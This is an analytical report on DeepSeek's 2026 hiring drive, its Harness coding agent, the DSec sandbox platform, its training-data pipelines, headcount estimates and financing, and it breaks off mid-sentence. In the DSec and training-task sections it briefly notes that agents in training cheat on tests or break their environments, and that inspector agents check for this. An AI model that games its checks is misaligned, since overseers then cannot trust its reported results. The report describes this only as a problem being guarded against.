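On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek published versions of several of its basic tools that run on Huawei's Ascend chips, including DeepGEMM for multiplying matrices, FlashMLA for attention and DeepEP for sending tokens between the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. It also released Ascend support for TileLang, a language for writing kernels. Shan and Patel think the two companies are helping each other, since Huawei has no leading AI laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028 or even 2027.

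On 1 December DeepSeek published the production version of DeepInfer, the inference framework it uses on Ascend chips to serve V4.1 Flash, a newer model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) says the code covers kernels, communication, memory management and task scheduling, the specialities DeepSeek advertised for in June. DeepInfer also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets other companies use it commercially. The release shows what these engineers do, but work on Ascend had started well before the June notice, so it doesn't show what the new recruits had achieved.

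DeepSeek also published figures from two hours of its live service. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens of input. Half of the requests got their first token of output within 277 milliseconds, and the answers then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. This is fast for such long inputs, and much of the speed comes from the cache. Ifeng reported that 97.2 per cent of the input was already cached, leaving only about 2,800 new tokens to process per request. A fully loaded card processed 26,030 new tokens a second, so each request needed about a tenth of a second of one card's time. An entirely new document of the same length would take nearly four seconds. Agents benefit most from the cache, because little of their long record changes between steps.

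At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, each Huawei Ascend card brought in about 118 yuan an hour. DeepSeek compared this with a competitor's published result. Ifeng inferred from the competitor's code that the result came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If so, the Huawei card earned about a third as much per hour as the Nvidia card. Earnings depend on prices as well as speed, so the ratio is not a direct measure of chip performance. But if it is roughly right, DeepSeek needs about three Huawei cards to earn as much as one Nvidia card. More cards mean more networking, more breakdowns and more work for the engineers who keep them running.

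## The agent, product and data jobs

A language model can only produce text. The software around it, called a harness, carries out actions such as opening files and running programs, and the two together make an agent. The Chinese AI news site 量子位 gives the formula "Model+Harness=Agent" in *DeepSeek缺Agent人才缺疯了！负责人各种贴广告* (2026). It compares the model to a car's engine and the harness to the steering wheel, gearbox and brakes.

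### One coding task, step by step

DeepSeek's product page for its harness shows a small edit to a function called "label". The function returns whatever name it receives, so a blank name produces a blank label. A user might ask the agent to fix this.

The harness first assembles the text the model will read: general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the working folder and the user's request. The model outputs a request in a fixed format, perhaps to search the project for "label". The harness recognises the format, checks that the user's settings allow the search, runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The model then requests the file and, after reading it, proposes replacing one line with two, which strip the spaces from the name and return "Untitled" if nothing is left. The harness makes the edit, then runs the project's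 tests when the model requests them. It adds any error message to the text so the model can try again. When the model answers without requesting a tool, the loop ends and the harness shows the user the change.

The text, known as the context, grows with every round, so the harness also manages what goes into it. It can shorten results, summarise the early part of a task, or save notes to a file as a simple form of long-term memory. It can also hand part of the job to a subagent, another run of the model that starts with a fresh context and returns only its conclusion. These methods save space, but a careless summary may leave out a detail the next step needs.

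Some of these decisions involve the people who train the model. V3.2 lost its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, so it had to work out its plan again during long tasks. The company changed this in *DeepSeek-V4*, which keeps its reasoning for as long as a conversation involves tools.

### What the Harness team's staff do

Harness researchers work on problems that have no agreed solution yet, including context management, long-term memory, cooperation between agents, and agents that improve themselves. They also design the tests that measure an agent's progress and write the rules for labelling data. DeepSeek asked for at least two years of research experience, a master's degree and respected publications, although it would relax the experience and degree requirements for outstanding candidates. In early 2025, it had asked for no work experience in its job advertisements.

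Engineers choose the harness's technical structure and build it. They use DeepSeek's internal tasks to find its faults, study user feedback and can also help look after the user community. Researchers and engineers both work with the model-training teams so that the model and harness develop together. 量子位 says that researchers push the boundary forward while engineers turn abilities into products, but adds that researchers must be able to build prototypes and engineers need some taste in research.

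Product managers connect these two groups with users and with outside developers who contribute to the code. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Starts Hiring for AI Coding Agent Team* lists nine competing products that DeepSeek wanted them to have used extensively, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Manus. Several do more than write code, an early sign that DeepSeek had a broader product in mind.

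### Cui Tianyi and the aim of matching Claude Code

Cui Tianyi earned admission through programming competitions to Zhejiang University, where Liang also studied. He won six gold medals in Asian regional rounds of the main international programming contest for university teams. He then spent nine years at the trading firm Jane Street, in Hong Kong and New York, and co-founded TSY Capital. He joined DeepSeek in March 2026 to head the Harness team, according to Chang in *DeepSeek’s Harness team races to recruit talent in booming AI agent market*.

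Chen Deli, a senior researcher, made the team public on 20 May when he advertised on X for a product manager and an engineer. In the post, which ForkLog reproduced, he said the team would build "Code Harness from the ground up" and joked that people might call it DeepSeek Code. He named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the standard to match. Liu (2026) reported in *China’s DeepSeek Starts Hiring for Agent Harness Team* that the recruits would work on a desktop agent from design to release. Cui began posting his own advertisements two days after Chen and added the researcher's job in June.

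DeepSeek had a commercial reason to want its own harness. Its models already worked inside Claude Code and similar programs, but the companies that made those programs decided what information the models received and which tools they had, and also learned how people used the combined product.

### The preview of 13 August

DeepSeek released a developer preview of DeepSeek Harness on 13 August, less than a day after the final version of V4-Pro. It published the source code under the MIT licence and warned that updates might break programs built on Harness. TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) compared Harness with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, while Chen had talked only about Claude Code.

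The harness is designed so that every capability is a plugin. A small core called Cordis loads and removes the plugins, which supply everything else, including the model, the tools, the storage, the user interface and the loop that alternates between the model and the tools. Developers can replace any plugin without changing DeepSeek's code, so they can also run a competitor's model. The harness keeps a permanent log of all the input the model receives, so developers can find the step where a task went wrong. It has several modes, including Standard, which has all the tools, and Minimal, which has only a command line and a file editor and is meant for testing what a model can do with little help.

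The news site 机器之心 had early access to DeepSeek Harness, and its article *刚刚，DeepSeek Harness震撼开源* (2026) counts more than 230 separate packages in the code. In the site's test, the harness running V4-Flash made a playable zombie-shooting game in just over 30 minutes without human help. The site then asked for a 3D animation of a well-known television scene about buying a watermelon, and found the result much better than one from OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Since V4-Flash is a far smaller model, 机器之心 gave the harness much of the credit.

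This is weak evidence for the harness, because the comparison changed the model and the harness together and used only one prompt. A fair test would run the same model in both harnesses. 机器之心 instead kept the harness and switched from V4-Flash to V4-Pro. The animation improved somewhat, but that is evidence about the models.

Among other developers, some thought the preview too similar to Pi, a small open-source coding agent, while others saw great potential, according to 白鲸实验室's *DeepSeek今年将扩招到1000人* (2026). Early interest came mainly from people who could install software from a command line. Usage rose quickly after DeepSeek released a desktop app on 29 September. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Harness Releases DAU Data for First Time, Topping 1.5 Million* gives DeepSeek's own figures: 271,000 daily users in the week to 30 September, 429,000 a week later and 1.54 million in the week to 4 November.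 These figures count only people using DeepSeek's official service, so they exclude anyone running the harness with another company's model.

Those users consumed about 92 trillion tokens a day, or roughly 60 million each. That is more than anyone could read or write, so most of it is probably the same context that agents send back to the model at every step. DeepSeek later published an average of about 98,000 tokens per request for its live service. If these users' requests were that long, the typical user's agents called the model some 600 times a day.

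Outside developers had written about 35,000 plugins, and around 60 per cent of active users had made or installed at least one. *DeepSeek Harness*, a page from Amplifying, a service that tracks coding agents, gives the product 15.7 per cent of GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark) among the agents tracked, but only 1.4 per cent of estimated demand on npm, the site where programmers get such tools. Part of the gap may come from the desktop app, which people download elsewhere, but many developers had clearly bookmarked the project without using it much.

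The Harness team also continued its research, and at the start of November it published a prototype that picks up programming requests from GitHub or the workplace chat program Feishu, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek team open-sources proactive coding agent research prototype* (2026). Such a tool could let colleagues give an agent work without opening a separate program.

### DSec and its test environments

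A model learns to be a good agent by attempting tasks, and each attempt needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the model can change files and run programs without harming anything else. DeepSeek built a platform named DSec to create sandboxes in very large numbers. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the platform serves reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the code.

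One training or evaluation job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes almost at once. A single unit of DSec, with about 160 servers, creates about three million sandboxes a day and has run about 380,000 at the same time, or roughly 2,400 per server. A server can run that many because an agent's sandbox is idle most of the time while the model generates its next action. About 90 per cent of the sandboxes measured used at most 5 per cent of the processing power they had requested.

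DSec offers four kinds of sandbox because stronger isolation costs more memory and time:

| Type | Typical use |
|---|---|
| Ready-made container for single calls | Compiling code, short programs |
| Container | Most software tasks; starts quickly but shares the core of its operating system with others |
| MicroVM (a small virtual computer) | Security tasks, operating a desktop |
| Full virtual machine | Android and other complete operating systems |

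Preparing the sandboxes is a large job. In one week the containers used more than 100,000 different sets of project files. Programs typically read only 4 to 13 per cent of an environment, so DSec fetches data when a program needs it instead of copying the whole environment first. In a test with 8,192 containers, this cut the time for the whole batch from over an hour to about 35 minutes. DSec also has to limit the damage when agents cheat or break their environment.

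Until V4.1, the program controlling an agent ran on the same GPU servers as training. If another job took over those servers, the program was lost, and the training software had to restore its progress by replaying a log of commands and their recorded results. DeepSeek has since moved the program into DSec, where an agent's attempt at a task can pause for hours and then continue.

DeepSeek advertised for 150 engineers in September, and one of the job titles was for DSec. According to 智东西's *DeepSeek急招150人，会用Agent成了硬性要求* (2026), some recruits would develop and maintain the platform and others would tune its lowest layers. A related job was to build a common framework for connecting and running different agents. Applicants had to use coding agents well enough to produce reliable code in languages they did not know. They also had to make the difficult technical decisions themselves and notice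 when an agent's solution was wrong.

### How records of work become training tasks

For each task, a harness records what the user wanted, what the model tried, which tests failed and what the user corrected. A start-up founder told 白鲸实验室 that such records could become an important source of data for improving coding models. DeepSeek was already using some of these records. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the technical report on the model it released in September, says that employees and outside partners use the newest model in their daily work and can choose to send back their sessions. For coding, DeepSeek keeps the sessions that were very complex or went badly, and adds popular public projects from GitHub.

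AI agents then do most of the conversion. One checks that a project runs in a container, picks a starting point and decides how to test a solution. A second sets up the environment and removes anything that reveals the answer. Several others attempt the task, and an inspector agent examines their work for errors and ways to cheat. If it finds a problem, a repair agent changes the task and the checks begin again.

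For the "label" function, for example, one test checks that a blank name produces "Untitled". The old code fails this test, and a correct solution passes it. Another test checks that an ordinary name still comes back unchanged, to catch fixes that break something else.

For office work, DeepSeek builds imitations of the business software that appears in the sessions, so that it can train a model without using a real customer database. It can also recreate the circumstances of a reported failure and train the model on them repeatedly.

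The report credits essentially all of the model's post-training gains to better tasks and environments, with no new algorithm. If this is right, people who can find useful tasks and recognise good work are as valuable to DeepSeek as people who invent training methods. It names employees, partners and public code as sources, so the 1.5 million users of DeepSeek Harness are so far only a potential source. DeepSeek trained the model in Claude Code, OpenCode and Pi as well as its own harness, presumably because many customers will keep using those programs.

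### Data for languages, medicine, law and conversation

In most subjects other than coding and mathematics, somebody has to decide what a good answer is, and the June notice advertised jobs doing this. Liu's Chinese article lists data product managers for emotional intelligence and for specialist fields, including medicine, law and less common languages. People in these jobs usually decide which examples a model needs, write the standards for judging them and organise the experts who apply those standards.

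白鲸实验室 reported that DeepSeek had neglected post-training because Liang considered it work for large companies. This is hard to believe of post-training as a whole, since R1's success came largely from reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training. The claim is more plausible for the laborious work, where specialists have to check examples one field at a time.

The language jobs suggest that DeepSeek wanted more users abroad. The Chinese term 小语种 normally covers foreign languages other than English, including some that are widely spoken. Machine translation is a cheap way to produce text in these languages, but DeepSeek removed poor translations from V4.1-Flash's training data because they added little information. It therefore needed other material and people who could judge it. The same report says DeepSeek brought in more experts from different fields to define what good data looks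 like.

Medicine and law point to professional customers, as well as ordinary people who ask a chatbot about a symptom or a tenancy agreement. A general editor may not notice that a well-written answer contains a dangerous dose or cites a law that no longer applies. Specialists can also judge when a chatbot should ask another question or send the person to a doctor.

Emotional intelligence matters most in the consumer app, where someone describing a break-up may want sympathy before advice. It is hard to score because the answer people like best may be the one that agrees with them. Creative writing is also hard to score, because no test can establish that a story is good. DeepSeek evaluated Chinese writing separately in *DeepSeek-V4*, alongside search, office tasks and coding.

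The June notice also included a job in AI product operations, focused on user experience and service. Staff in such roles typically follow complaints, find out what confuses users and report the problems to the developers. Along with the emotional-intelligence job, this one indicates that DeepSeek meant to improve its chat app, which it had considered closing only a year earlier.

The corporate jobs in personnel, law and finance are weaker evidence about any particular product, but they fit a company that now has several. DeepSeek Harness has terms of use and a privacy policy, and lawyers have to settle what DeepSeek may do with sessions from outside partners, which may contain confidential business information. Finance staff have to account for paying customers and, since June, outside shareholders. Personnel staff would have to recruit doctors, lawyers and linguists, whom DeepSeek's researchers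 are less likely to know from university.

### The office and computer-use jobs of 30 November

By 30 November DeepSeek was advertising for two more agent teams, in Hangzhou and Beijing, with places for interns and permanent staff. One works on office agents, which produce things like reports, spreadsheets and presentations. The other works on computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through the screen, as a person does with a mouse and keyboard. Such an agent can use programs that have no interface for other software, but it has to find the right button in an image of the screen and detect when a window has not opened. V4.1-Flash had made this more practical. DeepSeek trained it on images from the start and included records of people or agents using computers in the training data.

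Recruits for both teams look for an agent's weaknesses, design ways to measure them and prepare good training data. They need long experience with the leading agent products, a basic understanding of how models learn, and skill in writing prompts and in programming by describing to an AI what the code should do. DeepSeek also wants people with their own clear standard for good work.

For the office team, that standard covers a document's substance, clarity and design. Candidates could instead have substantial experience in professional or creative work. TechNode's *DeepSeek recruits for office and computer-use AI agent teams* (2026) adds that the computer-use team defines typical tasks and judges the results on real desktops. Its candidates should know a field's software or working methods in depth, or have evaluated agents that operate computers or browsers. An accountant who knows where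 errors go unnoticed in a bookkeeping program could be more useful here than another programmer.

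## How many people the plan means and how far it had got by December 2026

DeepSeek gave no starting headcount for its plan, so any estimate of how many people "at least double" means has to rely on outside figures. Those range from about 150 to about 300.

### The size of DeepSeek before the notice

The oldest figure for the size of DeepSeek's team is 160. Yicai Global reported in September 2026 that Liang had given this number for early 2025, when R1 made the company famous. Yicai did not say where he gave it, and added that DeepSeek had disclosed no newer figure.

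LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an English summary of an article from about March 2026, puts DeepSeek's total headcount at about 200. The research team had a little over a hundred people, and the main groups (model architecture, infrastructure and data) had a few dozen each. By then DeepSeek had outgrown High-Flyer and was the largest organisation Liang had ever managed.

Three more staff figures date from June 2026. The science writer Niko McCarty gave about 300 in notes of a visit dated 10 June. Leodex's *DeepSeek closes $7.4B funding round with employee non-poaching clause* (2026) mentions roughly 150 employees. On 26 June, the day after the notice, 姜 quoted the unnamed person close to DeepSeek as saying the staff had never exceeded 200.

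Leodex's figure is the weakest of these because it is a passing remark in an article about money. Most of the others are consistent with each other. If DeepSeek had 160 people in early 2025 and never more than 200, it grew by at most 40 in about a year and a half. 姜's source also said that more than half of the staff worked on algorithms, which agrees with LabIndex's figure of just over a hundred for the research team. However, both accounts rely on unnamed sources, who could be the same people.

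McCarty's figure is harder to fit in. Only 16 days separate it from the statement that DeepSeek had never had more than 200 staff, so growth can't explain the gap. Either one of the two is wrong or they count different people, and neither source explains who was included. One count may include interns and the other not. DeepSeek takes interns in every position, but students on internships in China don't normally sign an employment contract, so a company can leave them out of its staff count. The counts may also differ on people who work for both DeepSeek and High-Flyer, or who work for DeepSeek while the fund pays them. As a made-up example, 190 employees, 70 interns and 40 people on High-Flyer's payroll would make both statements true.

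The author lists of DeepSeek's papers suggest that its headcount depends heavily on who is counted. Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, writing for the Hoover Institution (2026), counted 223 researchers behind the company's first five main papers. When they added the papers on V3.2 and V4, the total rose to 356, even though they had tightened their rule for including someone. The total is cumulative, so it still includes anyone who helped with one model in 2024 and then left. But if DeepSeek never had more than 200 staff, at least 156 of the 356 had left by the time of V4 or had never counted as staff. Only 31 people appear on all seven papers. DeepSeek therefore seems to have had a small permanent core and many people who came and went, many of whom may have been interns.

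### What doubling every department requires

In the notice quoted by Wallstreetcn, DeepSeek said it planned to enlarge the 规模 ("size" or "scale") of all departments by at least 一倍 (100%), at least doubling them. AsiaOne took "size" to mean the number of staff, which is the natural reading, but DeepSeek did not say whether interns count.

To double, DeepSeek would need at least 320 people if it started with 160, 400 if it started with 200 and 600 if it started with 300. The minimum could be lower than 400 in the second case, because 姜's source said only that the staff had never exceeded 200. If DeepSeek had 180 people in June, 360 would be enough. If it had 400 in December, it would have met the target from a start of 200, but grown by only a third from a start of 300.

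Doubling every department is also a stricter target than doubling the company. Suppose DeepSeek had 200 people in three departments. The split below is invented, except that it puts a little over half of the staff in research, as 姜's source did.

| Department | June | Company doubles | Every department at least doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 110 | 140 | 220 |
| Engineering | 70 | 220 | 220 |
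| Corporate functions | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 400 | 480 |

The plan requires each department to at least double. In the middle column, the company as a whole has exactly doubled because engineering has more than tripled, but research has grown by only 27 per cent, so DeepSeek would have missed its target. To meet it without cutting engineering back, the company would need another 80 researchers, bringing its total staff to 480.

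It therefore matters what the departments were, and DeepSeek was apparently still deciding. Gelonghui's *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* gives a full transcript of the investor meeting that leaked in July. One investor asked Liang about the company's future organisation and planned size. Liang gave no number but said a larger staff made a formal structure necessary. Some departments would need a fairly strict hierarchy, while others could stay loose and flat. He said he was already making the change because many things could not move forward without it.

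Liang also said that the last model release had been in late April and that the next would probably come in late June, so the meeting must have taken place between those dates, no more than about two months before the notice. Like the minutes, the transcript is unconfirmed, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes the comments only as "widely attributed" to him. If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek was reorganizing its departments at about the time it announced that it was working to double them. If a company splits a department of 60 into two teams of 45, neither team has a June headcount to compare with, even though 50% more people now do the work. An office-agent team that did not exist in June has no starting headcount either.

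Some departments would have been easy to double. According to the transcript, DeepSeek needed only a few people to maintain the service through which developers use its models, and it had no sales or customer-service staff.

### The 150 vacancies of September

Cui gave the first figure for the campaign on the evening of 7 September, when he advertised about 150 vacancies at once. Liu reported that Cui called the number unprecedented and described the recruitment as a large, long-term investment. Cui counted the vacancies in "HC", short for headcount, which in Chinese companies usually means posts that management has approved.

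All the jobs were for back-end engineers or for engineers on DSec, the sandbox platform. Tao (2026) pointed out in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* that the list, unlike June's, had no research position. Cui was mainly looking for people with two to ten years' experience, but he also welcomed new graduates and others with less than two years, and would relax the range for outstanding candidates. Most of the jobs were in Beijing, with some in Hangzhou.

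This departed from DeepSeek's habit of hiring young people. According to LabIndex, more than 70 per cent of the 172 researchers who worked on its models up to R1 were under 30. Experienced engineers also take longer to start. They normally have to give their employer 30 days' notice, and many Chinese companies pay the annual bonus around the lunar new year, so someone who accepts an offer in November has a good reason to wait until spring.

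If DeepSeek filled all 150 vacancies and nobody left, it would grow by 94 per cent from a start of 160, by 75 per cent from 200 and by half from 300. Even from 160, this round alone would fall just short of doubling the company. The round came on top of any hiring that followed the June notice, but outsiders cannot simply add the two. Wallstreetcn's list of the June positions already includes back-end engineers, one of September's two job types. Some of the 150 may be posts that DeepSeek had failed to fill over the summer, or all of them may be new.

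A vacancy also adds an employee only after the company makes an offer and someone accepts it and starts work. Suppose DeepSeek made 120 offers for the 150 vacancies, 90 people accepted, and 60 had started by early December. Reports of a drive to hire 150 engineers would be correct, but the company would have only 60 more engineers. DeepSeek has published the number of vacancies only for this round, and it hasn't published the number of offers or new employees for any round.

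To double, a department must also replace the people who leave. A company of 200 that loses 20 people, for example, has to hire 220 to double. LabIndex lists four prominent researchers who had left DeepSeek since early 2025, including Guo Daya, a core author of R1, but reports that no larger group went with them. In the transcript, Liang says that fewer people leave DeepSeek than its competitors and that keeping the team stable is the one interest he cannot compromise on. Many people appear on the author lists only once, which is consistent with his claim if most of them were interns, but interns who return to university still reduce the headcount.

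### The reported target of 1,000

The next day, 白鲸实验室 published a much larger number. An unnamed investor at a leading firm told the site that DeepSeek's target for the year was a team of 1,000, about the size of its competitor Zhipu. The site did not explain how the investor knew this. In its headline, it stated that DeepSeek would expand to 1,000 during the year, although the investor had described that number only as a target.

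| Starting figure | At least double | 150 vacancies as a share of the start | 1,000 as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 (Liang, early 2025) | 320 | 94% | 6.3 |
| 200 (upper limit, 姜's source, June 2026) | 400 | 75% | 5.0 |
| 300 (McCarty, June 2026) | 600 | 50% | 3.3 |

The June notice set only a minimum, so a target of 1,000 doesn't contradict it. But DeepSeek would need 700 to 840 more people to reach that target, far more than the minimum requires, and the September vacancies would supply about a fifth of them. 白鲸实验室 also concluded that DeepSeek might be hiring many more than 150 people.

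The speed would be the difficult part. The notice came 27 weeks before the end of the year. DeepSeek never committed to doubling by then, but to do so it would have to add between 6 and 11 people a week. To reach 1,000 employees it would have to add between 26 and 31. If one in three people who reached the last of the usual three interviews got the job, reaching 1,000 would require some 80 to 90 final interviews a week for half a year, many of them presumably with the heads of departments that were new or being reorganised. A company can hire this fast, but it would be a big change for one that had added perhaps 40 people in the previous year and a half.

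The figure of 1,000 may include interns or people who had accepted a job but not yet started, which would make it easier to reach. It may also be an ambition that someone mentioned to an investor. Because it comes from one anonymous source and is unconfirmed, it is better evidence that people around DeepSeek expected very fast growth than of any particular headcount.

### Reports from October and November

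Ifeng reported on 27 October that the expansion was proceeding rapidly, citing several people familiar with the matter. One person close to DeepSeek said the company was presenting investors with a new growth plan that included a large increase in staff. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026) summarised Ifeng's report in English the same day and had no sources of its own.

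Ifeng's report is the best evidence that DeepSeek was actually hiring, not just advertising jobs, because several people described hiring that was already happening. The part about the plan for investors also makes the 1,000 somewhat more believable, since an investor could have heard such a number in a presentation. But Ifeng gave no headcount for October, no number of new employees and no target. Its sources were also talking while DeepSeek was raising money, when people close to a company have reason to describe it as growing fast.

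In November DeepSeek advertised for its office and computer-use agent teams, again without giving a number of vacancies. A Sina Finance commentary published on 30 November listed the June, September and November hiring rounds and remarked that the pace had hardly let up. The advertising had indeed continued, but it is plausible either that DeepSeek was growing quickly or that it was having trouble finding people. The commentary cites a report by Maimai, a Chinese professional network, on the first four months of 2026. According to the report, AI jobs had multiplied, and their share of all jobs in what Maimai calls the new economy had risen from 2.78 to 22.03 per cent. DeepSeek was competing with many other employers for the same engineers.

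### No figure showing that DeepSeek had doubled

By early December 2026, no published headcount showed that DeepSeek had doubled as a whole or in any department, though it had very probably grown. Doubling from 200 people since the June notice would have required a net gain of about nine people a week, which is possible for a company recruiting this hard. Doubling every department is less likely than doubling overall, because the only hiring round with a known number of vacancies was entirely for engineers.

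Indirect evidence doesn't show how far the plan had got. Johnston and Zegart's count of authors ends with V4 in April, two months before the notice, so it helps with the starting figure but not with progress since. A newer author list would show who had worked on a model, but it would leave out most people in finance or personnel and could include interns who had already left. Ifeng says only that DeepSeek's offices are mainly in Beijing and Hangzhou. Even a large new lease would show only how many people the company expected to have.

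Social-insurance records are more promising. Chinese companies report to the market regulator each year how many employees they insure, and they have until 30 June to file for the year before. No such figure for DeepSeek had come to light since October, and the filing for 2026 isn't due until the middle of 2027. To estimate the company's total from it, readers will have to add up any separate legal entities that employ DeepSeek's staff in different cities, and allow for interns, whom employers generally don't insure in the same way. They won't be able to estimate the size of each department, because the filings don't divide employees by department.

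## The financing behind the campaign

About ten days before the June notice, news came out that DeepSeek had completed its first funding round with outside investors. It raised about 51 billion yuan, which most English-language reports rounded to 50 billion, or $7.4 billion. By November it had raised roughly twice as much again. 姜 described the first round as the direct background to the notice and thought hiring was the most direct way to use the money. But paying several hundred recruits would take only a small share of these sums, so the funding probably helped recruitment more by giving DeepSeek's shares a price.

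### The first round, April to June

According to TMTPost figures that 姜 collected, DeepSeek opened talks in April 2026 at a valuation of about $10 billion. The valuation had passed $20 billion by 22 April and reached about $45 billion by 6 May, when a state fund for the chip industry was reportedly negotiating to lead the round. In mid-June 姜 put it at nearly $59 billion, or about 400 billion yuan, almost six times the April figure. Much of the rise probably came from investors competing for a place in the round, though DeepSeek also released the V4 preview during these weeks. The Information (2026) reported on 8 May that Liang planned to make the largest investment himself.

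The table compares the contributions that Liu and 姜 listed with the shares that 敖 found in company registration records (*DeepSeek首轮融资落地*, 2026). Most of the investors hold their DeepSeek shares through a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli.

| Investor | Reported contribution (billion yuan) | Share of Hangzhou Chengli |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 | not listed |
| Tencent | 10 | over 33% |
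| CATL group (batteries) | 5 | about 17% |
| NetEase | 3 | about 10% |
| JD.com | 3 | about 10% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | about 10% |
| Monolith | 3 | 9.7% |
| Loyal Valley Capital | 1.5 | 5% |
| Shixiang | 1.5 | 5% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 | invested directly |

### What the records confirm

DeepSeek very probably did not announce the completed round, although 姜 wrote that it had done so on 16 June. Liu wrote on the same day as 姜 that neither DeepSeek nor the investors had formally responded, and took the total from a 15 June listing on Tianyancha, a company-information site. 慢放 (2026), in *DeepSeek，终于接下了这500亿*, traced the news to The Information and also found no response. In late July, 舒 (2026), in *DeepSeek的悖论*, still described the terms and amounts as officially unconfirmed.

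Registration records are firmer evidence of the financing than unnamed sources. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's registered capital rose from 15 million yuan to almost 16.45 million on 14 July. Hangzhou Chengli became a shareholder with 8.52 per cent, and the state AI fund with 0.28 per cent. Several listed companies then disclosed that they had invested indirectly. One of them, the medical-device maker Andon Health, had invested 750 million yuan through a subsidiary. These companies' statements are also more reliable than unnamed sources because the companies answer to regulators for what they publish.

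The records imply a valuation of about 350 billion yuan, or $52 billion. If the state fund paid 0.98 billion yuan for 0.28 per cent, the whole company was worth 350 billion. The investors in Hangzhou Chengli paid about 30 billion for 8.52 per cent, which gives 352 billion. Both are post-money valuations, which include the new money. 证券时报 calculated 320 to 350 billion from the listed companies' disclosures. About 350 billion is therefore a better figure than the 400 billion on Tianyancha, which was the top of the range that Reuters' sources had expected before the deal closed, according to Outlook Business.

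Liang's 20 billion is harder to trace. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round* reports that he contributed through a partnership, but the outside investors account for practically all of Hangzhou Chengli. On 27 April, however, DeepSeek raised its registered capital from 10 million to 15 million yuan, and Liang subscribed for the whole increase, which took his direct stake from 1 to 34 per cent. He may have paid for those shares with the 20 billion, but the published records do not show whether he did. They support about 31 billion yuan of outside money, while the figure for Liang's contribution comes from press reports.

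### No votes and no poaching

DeepSeek's investors got no votes and no board seats, although investors who buy shares in a start-up normally get votes and a large one often gets a seat on the board. In a limited partnership such as Hangzhou Chengli, the limited partners supply the money and the general partner makes the decisions. Liang owns 99 per cent of the company that acts as Chengli's general partner, so he votes with the investors' shares as well as his own.

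The investors also had to accept a five-year lock-up, during which they cannot sell. In return, they receive financial information early and have priority in later rounds, according to 金融界's *传DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026). The Paypers reported one exception, the state AI fund, which invested directly, can vote and has no lock-up. Its 0.28 per cent stake is too small to outvote anyone. No outside shareholder can therefore block the hiring plan or force DeepSeek to make a profit sooner. The investors' main leverage is that they can decline to invest again.

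In his most important demand, Liang asked both large companies and venture funds not to hire DeepSeek's staff or suggest that they leave to start companies, 范 reported. Someone inside DeepSeek told 范 that this was basically true. Leodex called the demand a clause, but nobody has published the contract, so it could be an informal understanding.

The demand makes sense for both kinds of investor. Venture funds look for talented researchers to back, and a fund that knows DeepSeek well would know whom to approach. Tencent builds its own models and had already hired one of DeepSeek's researchers. But the promise does not bind ByteDance or Xiaomi, which had also hired people from DeepSeek and are not among the known investors. DeepSeek had to offer its staff something to keep them from leaving for those companies.

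### How a valuation helps to hire and keep people

Technology companies often pay employees partly in options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. DeepSeek had given staff options before June, but it had no outside investors, so nobody could tell what the options were worth. 金融界 wrote that they risked becoming waste paper. Meanwhile, shares of Zhipu, which went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, had at their peak risen to about 25 times their issue price. A researcher with offers from both companies could look up the value of Zhipu's shares but had to guess at DeepSeek's. 虎嗅's *500亿，梁文锋“不学”任正非了* (2026) argued that DeepSeek could repair its incentives only by raising money.

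Suppose an employee has options on 0.01 per cent of DeepSeek. After the first round, which valued the company at 350 billion yuan, those shares were worth 35 million yuan. The second round reportedly valued the existing shares at about 500 billion, which makes the same holding worth about 50 million. An early employee who can buy the shares for almost nothing would gain about 50 million yuan on paper, while someone who joined in July and has to pay the June price of 35 million would gain about 15 million.

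The July recruit benefits only if the valuation keeps rising, so options give early employees more reason to stay than they give new ones to join. Options also cost DeepSeek little cash. Three hundred grants of this size would take 3 per cent of the company from the other shareholders.

DeepSeek has not published the real terms. 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*, reported in November that the company had an option plan and had granted substantial amounts to important and long-serving employees, although the shareholder records showed no separate entity for staff shares. 冯 also noticed that news of departures had become rare since the first round. The options may partly explain this, as may the investors' promise not to poach staff.

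Paper wealth can also shrink. IT桔子's *起跑线还没过呢，香槟就开了* (2026), a sceptical commentary on the first round, cited a forecast that DeepSeek's annualised revenue would reach $700 million in 2026. A $50 billion valuation is about 70 times that. By the article's figures, investors valued OpenAI at about 34 times its revenue and Anthropic at about 30. 舒 warned of a further risk in five years, when investors will be free to sell and employees' options will mature at about the same time.

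Staff can normally turn options into cash only if the company lists on a stock market or offers to buy their shares. DeepSeek had hired an investment bank for a listing by September, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026), which cites Reuters. A source told 金融界 that Liang hoped to use the proceeds to strengthen incentives for key staff.

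### What 300 recruits would cost

If DeepSeek hires 300 people, enough to double the highest estimate of its June headcount, and each costs 1.5 million yuan a year in salary, bonus and social insurance, the recruits will cost 450 million yuan a year. That is 0.9 per cent of the 51 billion yuan, or 1.5 per cent of the 31 billion of outside money. The number of hires and the cost per person are both assumptions.

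The result does not depend much on the assumptions:

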